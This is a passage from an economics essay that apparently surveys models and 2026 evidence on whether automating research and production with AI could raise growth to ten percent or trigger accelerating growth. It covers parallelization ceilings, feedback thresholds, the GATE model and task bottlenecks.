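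Nobody knows the current share. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data even on how much AI companies spend on running models for research, and they ask the companies to publish those figures.

The calculation also assumes that AI's share stays fixed, which would require the price of AI labour to fall nearly as fast as its quantity rose. After ten years of tenfold annual growth, there would be ten billion times as much AI labour but only 15 times as much research effort.

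If people and equipment remained essential for the rest of the work, cheap AI labour would probably take up a shrinking share of spending, and growth in research effort would fall back towards 3 percent. But if AI learned to do more and more of the tasks that only people can do now, its share would rise and research effort would grow faster. Sustained growth therefore depends on how many research tasks AI can take over.

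### How many researchers can work at once

The idea production function also assumes that λ stays the same whether the number of researchers rises from 1,000 to 4,000 or from one billion to four billion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible for very large numbers. He imagines a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably in several rounds. With a good enough simulator, they could test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

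Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on useful research effort. Adding researchers speeds up progress only until effort reaches the ceiling. After that, extra researchers add nothing, so λ is in effect zero, until better tools or better ways of dividing the work raise the ceiling. One such improvement is software that lets a team of AI agents share a project. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually limited progress more than the ceiling has, but that this could change if the number of machine researchers grew very rapidly.

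Even research done by AI would have a limit, because some computations have to wait for the results of others and copies of one model may duplicate each other's work. Copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

But machines would have some advantages. Because new copies don't need years of training, Trammell expects a large, one-time rise in the ceiling when machines first replace human researchers. Fewer, faster researchers might also need less coordination. On Planned Obsolescence, Davidson points out that 100 million AIs thinking at 20 times human speed do as much thinking as 2 billion at human speed. Faster thinking would not shorten the experiments, however.

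The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell finds that if it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions of accelerating progress still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises even more slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell concludes that automation will probably still cause a technological explosion, but that we can't tell from past growth rates alone whether or when it will.

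Ten percent growth needs much less than an explosion. If γ is one third, the ceiling would have to rise by about 27 percent a year, far slower than tenfold growth in AI labour. Growth could therefore reach ten percent even if there were far too many AI researchers for all of them to be useful. But if the ceiling rose by only a few percent a year, extra AI researchers would eventually stop helping.

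Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, then measuring when extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way. The results would be much more informative about λ at these numbers than records of human research.

### What AI does in research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of AI labour inside a research organisation. Until June 2026, the company's agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

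OpenAI would have had about four times as much research labour as its staff alone could provide if an hour of an agent's work equalled an hour of a researcher's, but the company doesn't claim that it does. People still decided what to study and which results to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main limits on progress, and says that a lack of computing capacity may also matter more.

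In one survey reported by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In another, Anthropic's researchers estimated about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even an accurate estimate would overstate the gain in research, because people's work is only one input to research.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a harder part of the job, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. They created eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and training a language model. The AI under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carried it out, to minimize the effect of programming skill on the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt served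 as the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain score, an AI twice as efficient would need 20. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

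Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, has doubled only about every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. If three-month doublings continued, efficiency would rise 16-fold in a year while the quality of results would rise less than twofold, so the efficiency trend would be a poor estimate of growth in research effort.

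Solutions to the problems were also easier to check than most research. Every attempt received quick, reliable scores, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. With so few problems, that drop could be due to chance. Human experts were better at recognising when an improvement was only noise. The test also left out choosing which problem to study, which matters a great deal in most research.

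Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by how far they went beyond published methods. Most either tuned a known method or combined several, and some changed part of one. None contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this is weak evidence on whether AI is worse at invention than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

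AI agents have done less well on longer, less structured research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents could do the engineering but struggled with critical parts of the research. A second model, working with different software, failed in similar ways. Two cases are a small sample, and models have improved since, but these tasks are closer to a human researcher's work than a set of quickly scored problems.

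### Research outside software and mathematics

According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17 percent of new papers acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These shares don't measure how much faster research is going, because an acknowledgement may mean anything from help with wording to a central idea, and authors may have become more willing to mention AI.

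Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer or a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment. Software is similar, since a developer can test a program in minutes. Most of the research that raises incomes is in areas such as medicines, materials, crops and manufacturing, where testing an idea usually takes longer and costs more.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish between AI getting better at improving algorithms and AI getting better at useful work in general. The first could accelerate without the second. They expect that AI might solve long-standing problems in mathematics and help discover new materials while progress stays slow in messier fields. They add that the gains could spread, for example if AI discovered better ways for models to learn from little data.

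MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic. They argue that overall technological progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could deliver a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine stood still. That may be true if we count discoveries, but it is less convincing for income, because each field must then be weighted by how much it adds to output. Computer chips, for example, improved far faster than incomes for more than four decades.

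Economy-wide research effort could still grow by 27 percent a year, but only if AI took on a large and probably rising share of the work in many fields. The results from 2026 make that easier to imagine, particularly for choosing experiments, which people might have expected to remain a human skill for longer. They don't yet measure AI's contribution to research in the industries that produce most of what people buy.

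## Automated research and the threshold for accelerating growth

If AI can do research, economic growth could itself produce some of the growth in research effort. A richer economy can buy more machines to do research, and their discoveries make the economy richer still. If this feedback were strong enough, growth would keep accelerating rather than settle at ten percent or any other rate.

Human researchers no longer provide such a loop, because people in richer countries don't have more children. Davidson argues that machines could restore it, because an economy can build more of them as it grows.

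### A formula for partly automated research

Jones considers the possibility that machines replace people as researchers. Suppose they do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and people do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, research effort is

R = machines^α × people^(1−α)

If α is 0.5, research effort grows by 2.5 percent when the number of machines grows by 4 percent and the number of people by 1 percent.

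If the economy always spends the same share of its output on research machines, their number grows as fast as total output, at the growth rate of ideas plus the growth rate of the population, n. The number of human researchers grows at n. Research effort therefore grows at

growth of R = α × (growth of A + n) + (1 − α) × n = n + α × growth of A

With λ equal to 1, steady growth requires research effort to grow β times as fast as ideas. Combining the two conditions gives

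growth of A = n/(β − α)

When the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, keeping up that pace takes β percent more research effort. The same 1 percent also leads to enough new machines to raise research effort by α percent, so population growth has to supply only the remaining β − α percent. If α reaches β, the machines supply all the extra effort, and growth has no steady rate.

The table shows long-run idea growth when the population grows by 1 percent a year. The β of two thirds is only illustrative and is far below the value of about 3 that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the American economy.

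| Share of research tasks automated (α) | Idea growth if β = 2/3 | Idea growth if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.40% |
| 0.57 | about 10% | 0.41% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.42% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 0.43% |
| 1 | no steady rate | 0.5% |

With the low β, growth could hold steady at ten percent a year, but only within a narrow range of automation. For growth to stay between 8 and 12 percent, machines would have to do between 54 and 58 percent of research tasks. If automation kept advancing, the economy would soon leave that range, and once machines did 67 percent of the tasks, growth would start to accelerate without limit.

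The range also shrinks as population growth slows. If the population grew by only 0.1 percent a year, economic growth would stay between 8 and 12 percent only within a range of 0.4 percentage points of automation. With a constant population, economic growth would either fade towards zero or accelerate, unless α exactly equaled β. Since the world's population may soon stop growing, steady growth of ten percent looks like the least likely result of this feedback.

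With a β of 3, the feedback adds little to growth. Even full automation of research raises long-run growth only from n/3 to n/2, as Trammell and Korinek also calculate. That is from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

Allowing for duplicated research doesn't change this conclusion. For any λ, the formula becomes

growth of A = n/(1/γ − α)

so growth accelerates only if α is above 1/γ. With γ at one third, machines would have to do 300 percent of research tasks, which is impossible. With γ at one half, they would have to do 200 percent. Only a γ above 1 allows automated research to make growth accelerate in this model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reaches the same boundary for full automation: an explosion is possible if β is below 1, with λ set to 1.

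### Whether machine researchers would face a higher γ

Economists have estimated γ from research by people, and it might be higher for machines. Trammell and Korinek point out that a larger budget for human research buys more researchers, who can exchange information only slowly. A larger budget for AI could instead buy one bigger system, and doubling its size might help more than doubling the number of researchers. Ideas may get harder to find partly because new discoveries combine many old ones, and no person can keep enough of them in mind. A large AI model might combine more of them, which would lower β.

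Copying the best researcher would also avoid the decline in average ability that Ekerdt and Wu found as research expanded. Without that decline, they estimate γ to be about three fifths. Full automation would then raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year, a big improvement, but γ is still well below 1.

However, research may need information that comes only from making and using things. For example, engineers learn how a product fails after customers have used it for years. If AI researchers depend on such experience, even a huge number of them would have to wait for the economy to produce it, and their useful output would grow no faster than the economy.

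Firms might also lose the incentive to invest in research. In many growth models, an inventor earns profits only until a rival invents something better. If AI sped up every firm's research, those profits would last less time, and at some point research would no longer be profitable. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which automating one stage of research lowers growth for this reason. Many models of this type already treat capital as the only input to research, and growth in them still doesn't accelerate. The objection is weaker for research that governments fund, or for a company so far ahead that rivals can't quickly replace its products.

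### Why the feedback starts slowly

Suppose β is two thirds, machines already do all research, and ideas are improving by 1 percent a year. The economy is well past the threshold, but idea growth would still take about 112 years to reach 10 percent. At 1 percent growth, better ideas raise output enough to add only about 1 percent more machines each year, so the feedback is weak.

At an α of 0.57, the long-run growth rate is 10 percent, but growth would take about 240 years to get halfway there. The adjustment is so slow because β − α, which is small here, replaces β in the half-life formula.

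A sudden increase in research effort would change this. If cheap AI labour first pushed idea growth up to 10 percent, the feedback at an α of 0.57 would keep it there. With full automation, growth would rise from 10 to 20 percent in about 12 years and become infinite in the model 14 years after that. With β at 3, by contrast, half of the extra growth would disappear within about five years even with full automation, and within about three years without any automation.

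Such a jump is conceivable. Trammell and Korinek combine an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second with data on chip sales. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human researchers. The capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months. They expect automated research to bring a period of rapid growth, even if it could not sustain that growth forever.

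### Adding software, chips and production

In the formula n/(β − α), the economy can buy more research machines but the machines never get better. Automating part of ordinary production would strengthen the feedback even then, because each discovery would raise output by more and so pay for more machines. Trammell and Korinek give the condition for a constant population and fully automated research. Growth accelerates if

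λ/(1 − capital's share of production) > β

Capital's share is now about one third, so with λ at 1, the left side is 1.5. If β is 3, the left side has to exceed 3, which would require capital's share to rise above two thirds.

In 2019, Jones and two co-authors published a proof that growth in such a model reaches infinity at a finite date. Jones explains in a short research note, *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), that the proof contained an error, which Trammell found. Trammell supplied a correct proof, and in December 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced another, which Jones calls elegant.

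The machines also improve. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and better chips let the same budget buy more computing power. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these improvements in a semi-endogenous model with several research sectors, where discoveries in one sector make research in the others more productive. In this model, growth is "explosive", meaning that it keeps accelerating, if the technological feedback between sectors and the economic feedback from higher output together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

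A simplified calculation with published estimates shows how much the extra feedback matters. Let machines do a share f of the work in every kind of research and in production, and hold the human population constant. The supply of AI labour then grows at

growth of AI labour = growth of software efficiency + growth of chip performance + growth of output

Output is in the equation because a richer economy buys more chips. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, research effort in each sector rises by f percent, and that sector's technology eventually rises by f times its γ percent.

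γ is about 5 for chips, based on measurements of Moore's law. A reasonable round figure for software is 1. For all other technology, γ is one third, but better technology also leads to more capital, which increases the effect on output by half, to 0.5. AI labour also raises output directly, by doing a share f of the work.

| Feedback | Extra AI labour from each 1 percent of AI labour |
|---|---|
| Better software | 1 × f |
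| Better chips | 5 × f |
| Other technology, which raises output | 0.5 × f |
| AI labour in production, which raises output | 1 × f |
| Total | 7.5 × f |

Growth accelerates if the total is above 1, because each round of improvement then leads to a larger one. The threshold for f is 1/7.5, or about 13 percent.

This threshold is far below the impossible 300 percent in the simpler model. Two thirds of the total comes from chips. If machines took over only chip research, the condition would be 5 × f > 1, and the threshold would be 20 percent. If they took over only software research, the condition would be 1 × f > 1, and even full automation would only reach the boundary. If chips stopped improving and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 40 percent.

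The γ of 5 for chips is therefore the estimate that most needs scrutiny. Trammell and Korinek note that it assumes the chip industry did not benefit from research elsewhere. If much of the progress came from better lasers, chemicals and machine tools developed in other industries, chip researchers achieved less themselves and their γ is lower. With a γ of 1 for chips, the threshold would be 29 percent. The estimate of 5 is also based on transistors per chip rather than AI work per dollar, and transistors can't keep shrinking for ever.

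If AI labour grew tenfold a year, it would need to account for about 11 percent of research spending to produce ten percent income growth. That share is close to a threshold of 13 percent, so a boom in chip investment could bring growth near ten percent at about the level of automation at which the feedback would become self-sustaining.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years.

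In the simplified calculation, those shares give a total of 1 + 0.05 × 6.5, or 1.3, so growth would accelerate. It would still accelerate with any γ for software above about 0.68. The same kind of feedback can take a century in one model and six years in another, probably because AI already improves so quickly. The feedback gets stronger each time a technology doubles, and AI software now doubles in efficiency in less than a year, whereas the economy's stock of ideas took about 70 years to double.

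In these calculations, tasks substitute easily for one another, so a few slow tasks can't hold up the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, reach a more sceptical conclusion from three other semi-endogenous models. AI makes each researcher more productive in the first, raises the effective number of researchers in the second, and helps researchers build on earlier discoveries in the third. Simulations with American data produced a growth explosion (30 percent a year or more) only under specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values. AI could cause a brief surge, but might not by itself speed up idea growth indefinitely.

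Part of the disagreement is about AI rather than economics. Almeida and colleagues ruled out artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, because in January 2024 they considered it science fiction. Their results are a fair guide to the effects of AI as a research tool, but are little help in predicting the effects of machines that could take over whole research jobs.

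### Whether AI software can speed up its own improvement

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

Suppose AI does all the research on its own software and doubles the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If γ for software is 1, maintaining the rate of progress takes twice as much research, and progress continues at the same speed. If γ is 0.8, it takes 2.4 times as much, and progress slows down. If γ is 1.25, it takes only 1.7 times as much, and progress accelerates.

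Estimates of γ for software fall on both sides of 1. Trammell and Korinek report that the computation needed for many AI abilities has halved each year, which means efficiency has doubled, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, so γ would be above 1. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and computing power for experiments as inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, and so has algorithmic efficiency on one estimate, which makes γ equal to 1. If efficiency only doubled each year, γ would be 0.6, and on the highest estimate, a tenfold yearly gain, it would be 2.1.

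The computing power needed for experiments could weaken the loop considerably. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If AI replaced all the researchers but the experiments took as much computing power as before, automation would cover only a third of research, and even a γ of 2.1 would give a total of just 0.7. More efficient software might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would strengthen the loop again. One study tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but its results were inconclusive.

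Cunningham and colleagues also estimate a threshold from the abilities of actual AI models. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1

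The return to research corresponds to γ for software, which is set at 1. The last term is 6.5, because algorithms must become about 15 percent more efficient to raise the score by one point (1/6.5 is about 0.15). With γ at 1, the next improvement of that size takes about 15 percent more research effort. So each additional point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, or progress will slow once computing power and the number of human researchers stop growing.

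Nobody has measured the actual gain, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on programmers' productivity was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Meeting the 15 percent threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

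Even 9 percent is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is likely an overestimate and people's work is only one input to research. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the rough estimate of 9 percent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, and better data on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves could change the conclusion.

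Cunningham and colleagues left growth in chips and in AI companies' revenue out of this calculation, while Davidson and colleagues rely on both. So even if software progress doesn't accelerate by itself, it could still be part of a larger feedback loop that does.

### Why faster AI progress might not reach the economy

Even if AI began to speed up its own development, the acceleration could stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end when AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computation at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Some parts of the software also have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, it can at most double that use.

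The acceleration could also stop if developers could no longer add computing power. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, AI ability eventually levels off once training computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. This example may exaggerate the problem, since developers have had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with a fixed amount of computing power.

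Incomes also depend on which AI capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the benefit they get from better algorithms must not shrink too quickly. If algorithms started improving twice as fast but each improvement added only half as much to broad capabilities, those capabilities would grow no faster than before.

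### Machines that make machines

Growth could also reach ten percent without any speedup in research, if machines did all the work of production, including building more machines. Output would then grow in proportion to their number. Trammell and Korinek give the equation for this case:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose machines worth $100 billion produce $60 billion of output a year. The economy consumes three quarters of it and puts the remaining $15 billion into new machines, while $5 billion worth of old ones wear out. The stock rises to $110 billion. In rates,

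0.25 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.10

Even if technology doesn't improve, total output grows by 10 percent a year, and output per person grows by 10 percent minus population growth.

The machines must be productive relative to their cost. If $100 billion worth of machines produced only $33 billion a year, growth would be 3.3 percent, and reaching ten percent would require saving 45 percent of output. Even robots that could do every job would not bring ten percent growth at an ordinary saving rate if they were expensive to build.

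If technology does improve, growth accelerates. Suppose output per unit of capital starts at 0.6 and rises by 2 percent a year. Growth would be 10 percent at first, 13 percent after ten years and 25 percent after 35. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect automating production to raise growth more than automating research alone, because once production is automated, the ordinary technological progress that now produces steady growth would make growth accelerate.

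Natural resources could limit this process because nobody can manufacture more land. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and they consider a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. If land's share were 5 percent and machines could do everything else, long-run growth would be

growth = growth of technology/0.05

Growth would then settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating, but that rate would be 20 times the rate of technological progress. Technological progress of 0.5 percent a year, roughly the rate at which TFP in American business has grown since 2003, would be enough for ten percent growth. This result depends on land's share staying at 5 percent. If resources became scarcer and their share rose to 20 percent, the same progress would bring growth of only 2.5 percent.

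Machines might also become able to build other machines before they can replace people in restaurants, schools and hospitals. Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which people are still needed to make consumer goods. Consumption then grows at capital's growth rate multiplied by its share in producing those goods. If that share is one third, ten percent annual growth in the number of machines raises consumption by only 3.3 percent a year. For consumption to grow by ten percent, the number of machines would have to grow by 30 percent.

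### Epoch AI's model of the transition

*GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, combines several of these feedbacks. One part converts investment in chips and AI research into computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. Another converts that computing power into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The last part calculates output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that is best for consumers over time.

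In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in world output can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They then made the model more conservative by assuming that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to others. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

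The dates in the model are clearly wrong. Its standard version predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. It also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, which is 50 times the $500 billion OpenAI plans to spend on its Stargate data centres. The model's planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for investors' uncertainty and for companies capturing only part of the benefit, investment fell only to about 15 percent of output.

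They take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. Few investors would pass up returns that large for long, and the model ignores many obstacles, such as the cost of robots for physical work and the time companies need to adopt new technology.

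The link between automation and growth is more useful than the dates, but it depends on the investment. AI that can do 40 percent of tasks adds little to output until there are enough chips to do those tasks worldwide. So the model predicts 12 percent growth for a society that invests on that scale.

Other omissions make the model too cautious. *GATE* leaves out productivity growth from technologies other than AI, so its AI workers never discover a better medicine or manufacturing process. According to Potlogea and Ho, some AI researchers also object that it excludes the rapid software feedback that Davidson and colleagues study.

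## Tasks that stay slow: limits in research and production

Plentiful machine work often can't make up for a shortage of something else, although most calculations of accelerating growth assume it can. A hospital with instant, perfect diagnosis could not treat ten times as many patients with the same nurses and beds. AI's effect on growth therefore also depends on the tasks it doesn't speed up.

### Why cheap things shrink as a share of spending

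The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, people use about 0.5 percent more of it relative to the other. If its relative price falls to a quarter of what it was, they use twice as much of it and spend half as much on it, again relative to the other. An input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending if the elasticity is below 1 and a larger share if it is above 1.

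Industries where productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's effect, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

A shift in spending toward slow tasks lowers growth because an economy's growth rate is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose half of spending goes to tasks whose output grows by 20 percent a year, and half to tasks whose output grows by 1 percent. Total output grows by 10.5 percent at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, the fast tasks' share of spending falls to 9 percent after 12 years, and growth falls to 2.7 percent.

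Computers seem to fit this pattern, as they became vastly cheaper without speeding up economic growth. Jones and Tonetti show that information technology's share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall. The earlier rise suggests that the share can grow for a while if firms find new uses for computers quickly enough.

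### If some tasks became free

With an elasticity of 0.5, tasks combine like the steps of a computer program that run one after another. If a step that takes 30 percent of the running time becomes instant, the program needs only 70 percent as long, so it runs 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. In the same way, if tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

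Adding 8 percentage points a year to growth for ten years multiplies income by about 2.2. For that to happen, tasks that now account for about 55 percent of all spending (s ≈ 0.55) would have to become free within a decade.

This formula assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, as if the people AI replaced did no other work. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, those tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many resources. Output would then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s)², and an s of about 0.33 would be enough.

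For any elasticity e below 1, output would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power e/(1 − e) if the other tasks stay the same, and to the power 1/(1 − e) if the freed resources move to those tasks. The table shows the resulting multiples.

| Share of spending that becomes free | Elasticity 0.5, other tasks unchanged | Elasticity 0.5, resources move | Elasticity 0.3, other tasks unchanged | Elasticity 0.3, resources move |
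|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 55% | 2.2 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

Jones and Tonetti assume that other tasks stay the same. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI did all of it at no cost, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3.

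That figure is probably too low for the long run, because many office workers would eventually find other jobs. If they all did, and were as productive as before, the gain would be almost 80 percent. But retraining takes years, and a good accountant may not make a good nurse, so the gain within a decade would probably be between the two figures.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

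Slow tasks can keep growth from accelerating even when machines do nearly everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy where people or machines can do each task and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Every year, firms automate the same fraction of the tasks not yet automated. The automated share approaches 100 percent, but growth settles at a steady rate, 2 percent a year in their example. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

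Growth continues because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Its long-run rate is

growth = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year/(1 − e)

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth, and automating 5 percent produces 10 percent. So slow tasks don't rule out ten percent growth, but sustaining it would require firms to automate about half of the remaining human tasks every 14 years.

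In this example, automation is the only kind of technological progress. If the machines also improve, growth generally doesn't stay steady and may rise. If automation is very rapid, machines instead earn almost all income, and growth depends on how quickly the economy can build more of them.

The same reasoning applies to research. If AI takes over some research tasks and then stops advancing, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and in the long run ideas grow no faster than before. If AI keeps taking over more of them, research effort grows by

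growth in the number of researchers + fraction of remaining research tasks automated each year/(1 − e)

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year and the elasticity is 0.5. AI must then take over 12 percent of the remaining human research tasks every year for research effort to grow by 27 percent a year, the rate that ten percent income growth requires. After 20 years, people would do 9 percent of the research tasks they do now.

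Some tasks may stay slow even if machines do them. Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem, a law of physics, limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work, and greater intelligence can't change that.

### What past automation suggests about the future

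Jones and Tonetti estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks, using data on American private business from 1950 to 2023 and separate data on farming and four other industries. No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the tasks each industry needs and judge which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, and firms have since automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

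By one estimate, if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved just as fast. Improving the machines that did the same tasks would have added less and less to growth.

The estimates depend heavily on the AI tool's judgements. In the main results, machines improved at automated tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

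Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 rather than estimating it. They base this on other economists' studies of how easily capital can replace labour. The preferred estimate in one review of those studies is 0.3, while recent estimates range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks.

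If the elasticity is 0.3, ten percent growth from automation alone would require firms to automate 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, about four times the past rate. In the computer industry, where automation was fastest, the rate was only 4.2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about their paper, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because AI might automate tasks sooner than Jones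 and Tonetti consider.

So even a model with severe bottlenecks allows ten percent growth within 15 years if shops, hospitals and building sites change as fast as computer manufacturing did, which is a very demanding condition. The dates also deserve little weight. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) quotes an earlier version of the paper in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Some of the difference may come from comparing different scenarios.

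Coey thinks these bottlenecks, or "weak links", largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers. The outcome depends especially on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which machines never learn 5 percent of tasks, perhaps including running a kindergarten class or rewiring an old building. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited output from all the automated tasks would raise total output only about 3.6-fold if output from the remaining 5 percent stayed the same. That is enough for about 13 years of ten percent growth. Afterwards, output per person would grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks.

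### Slow tasks within research

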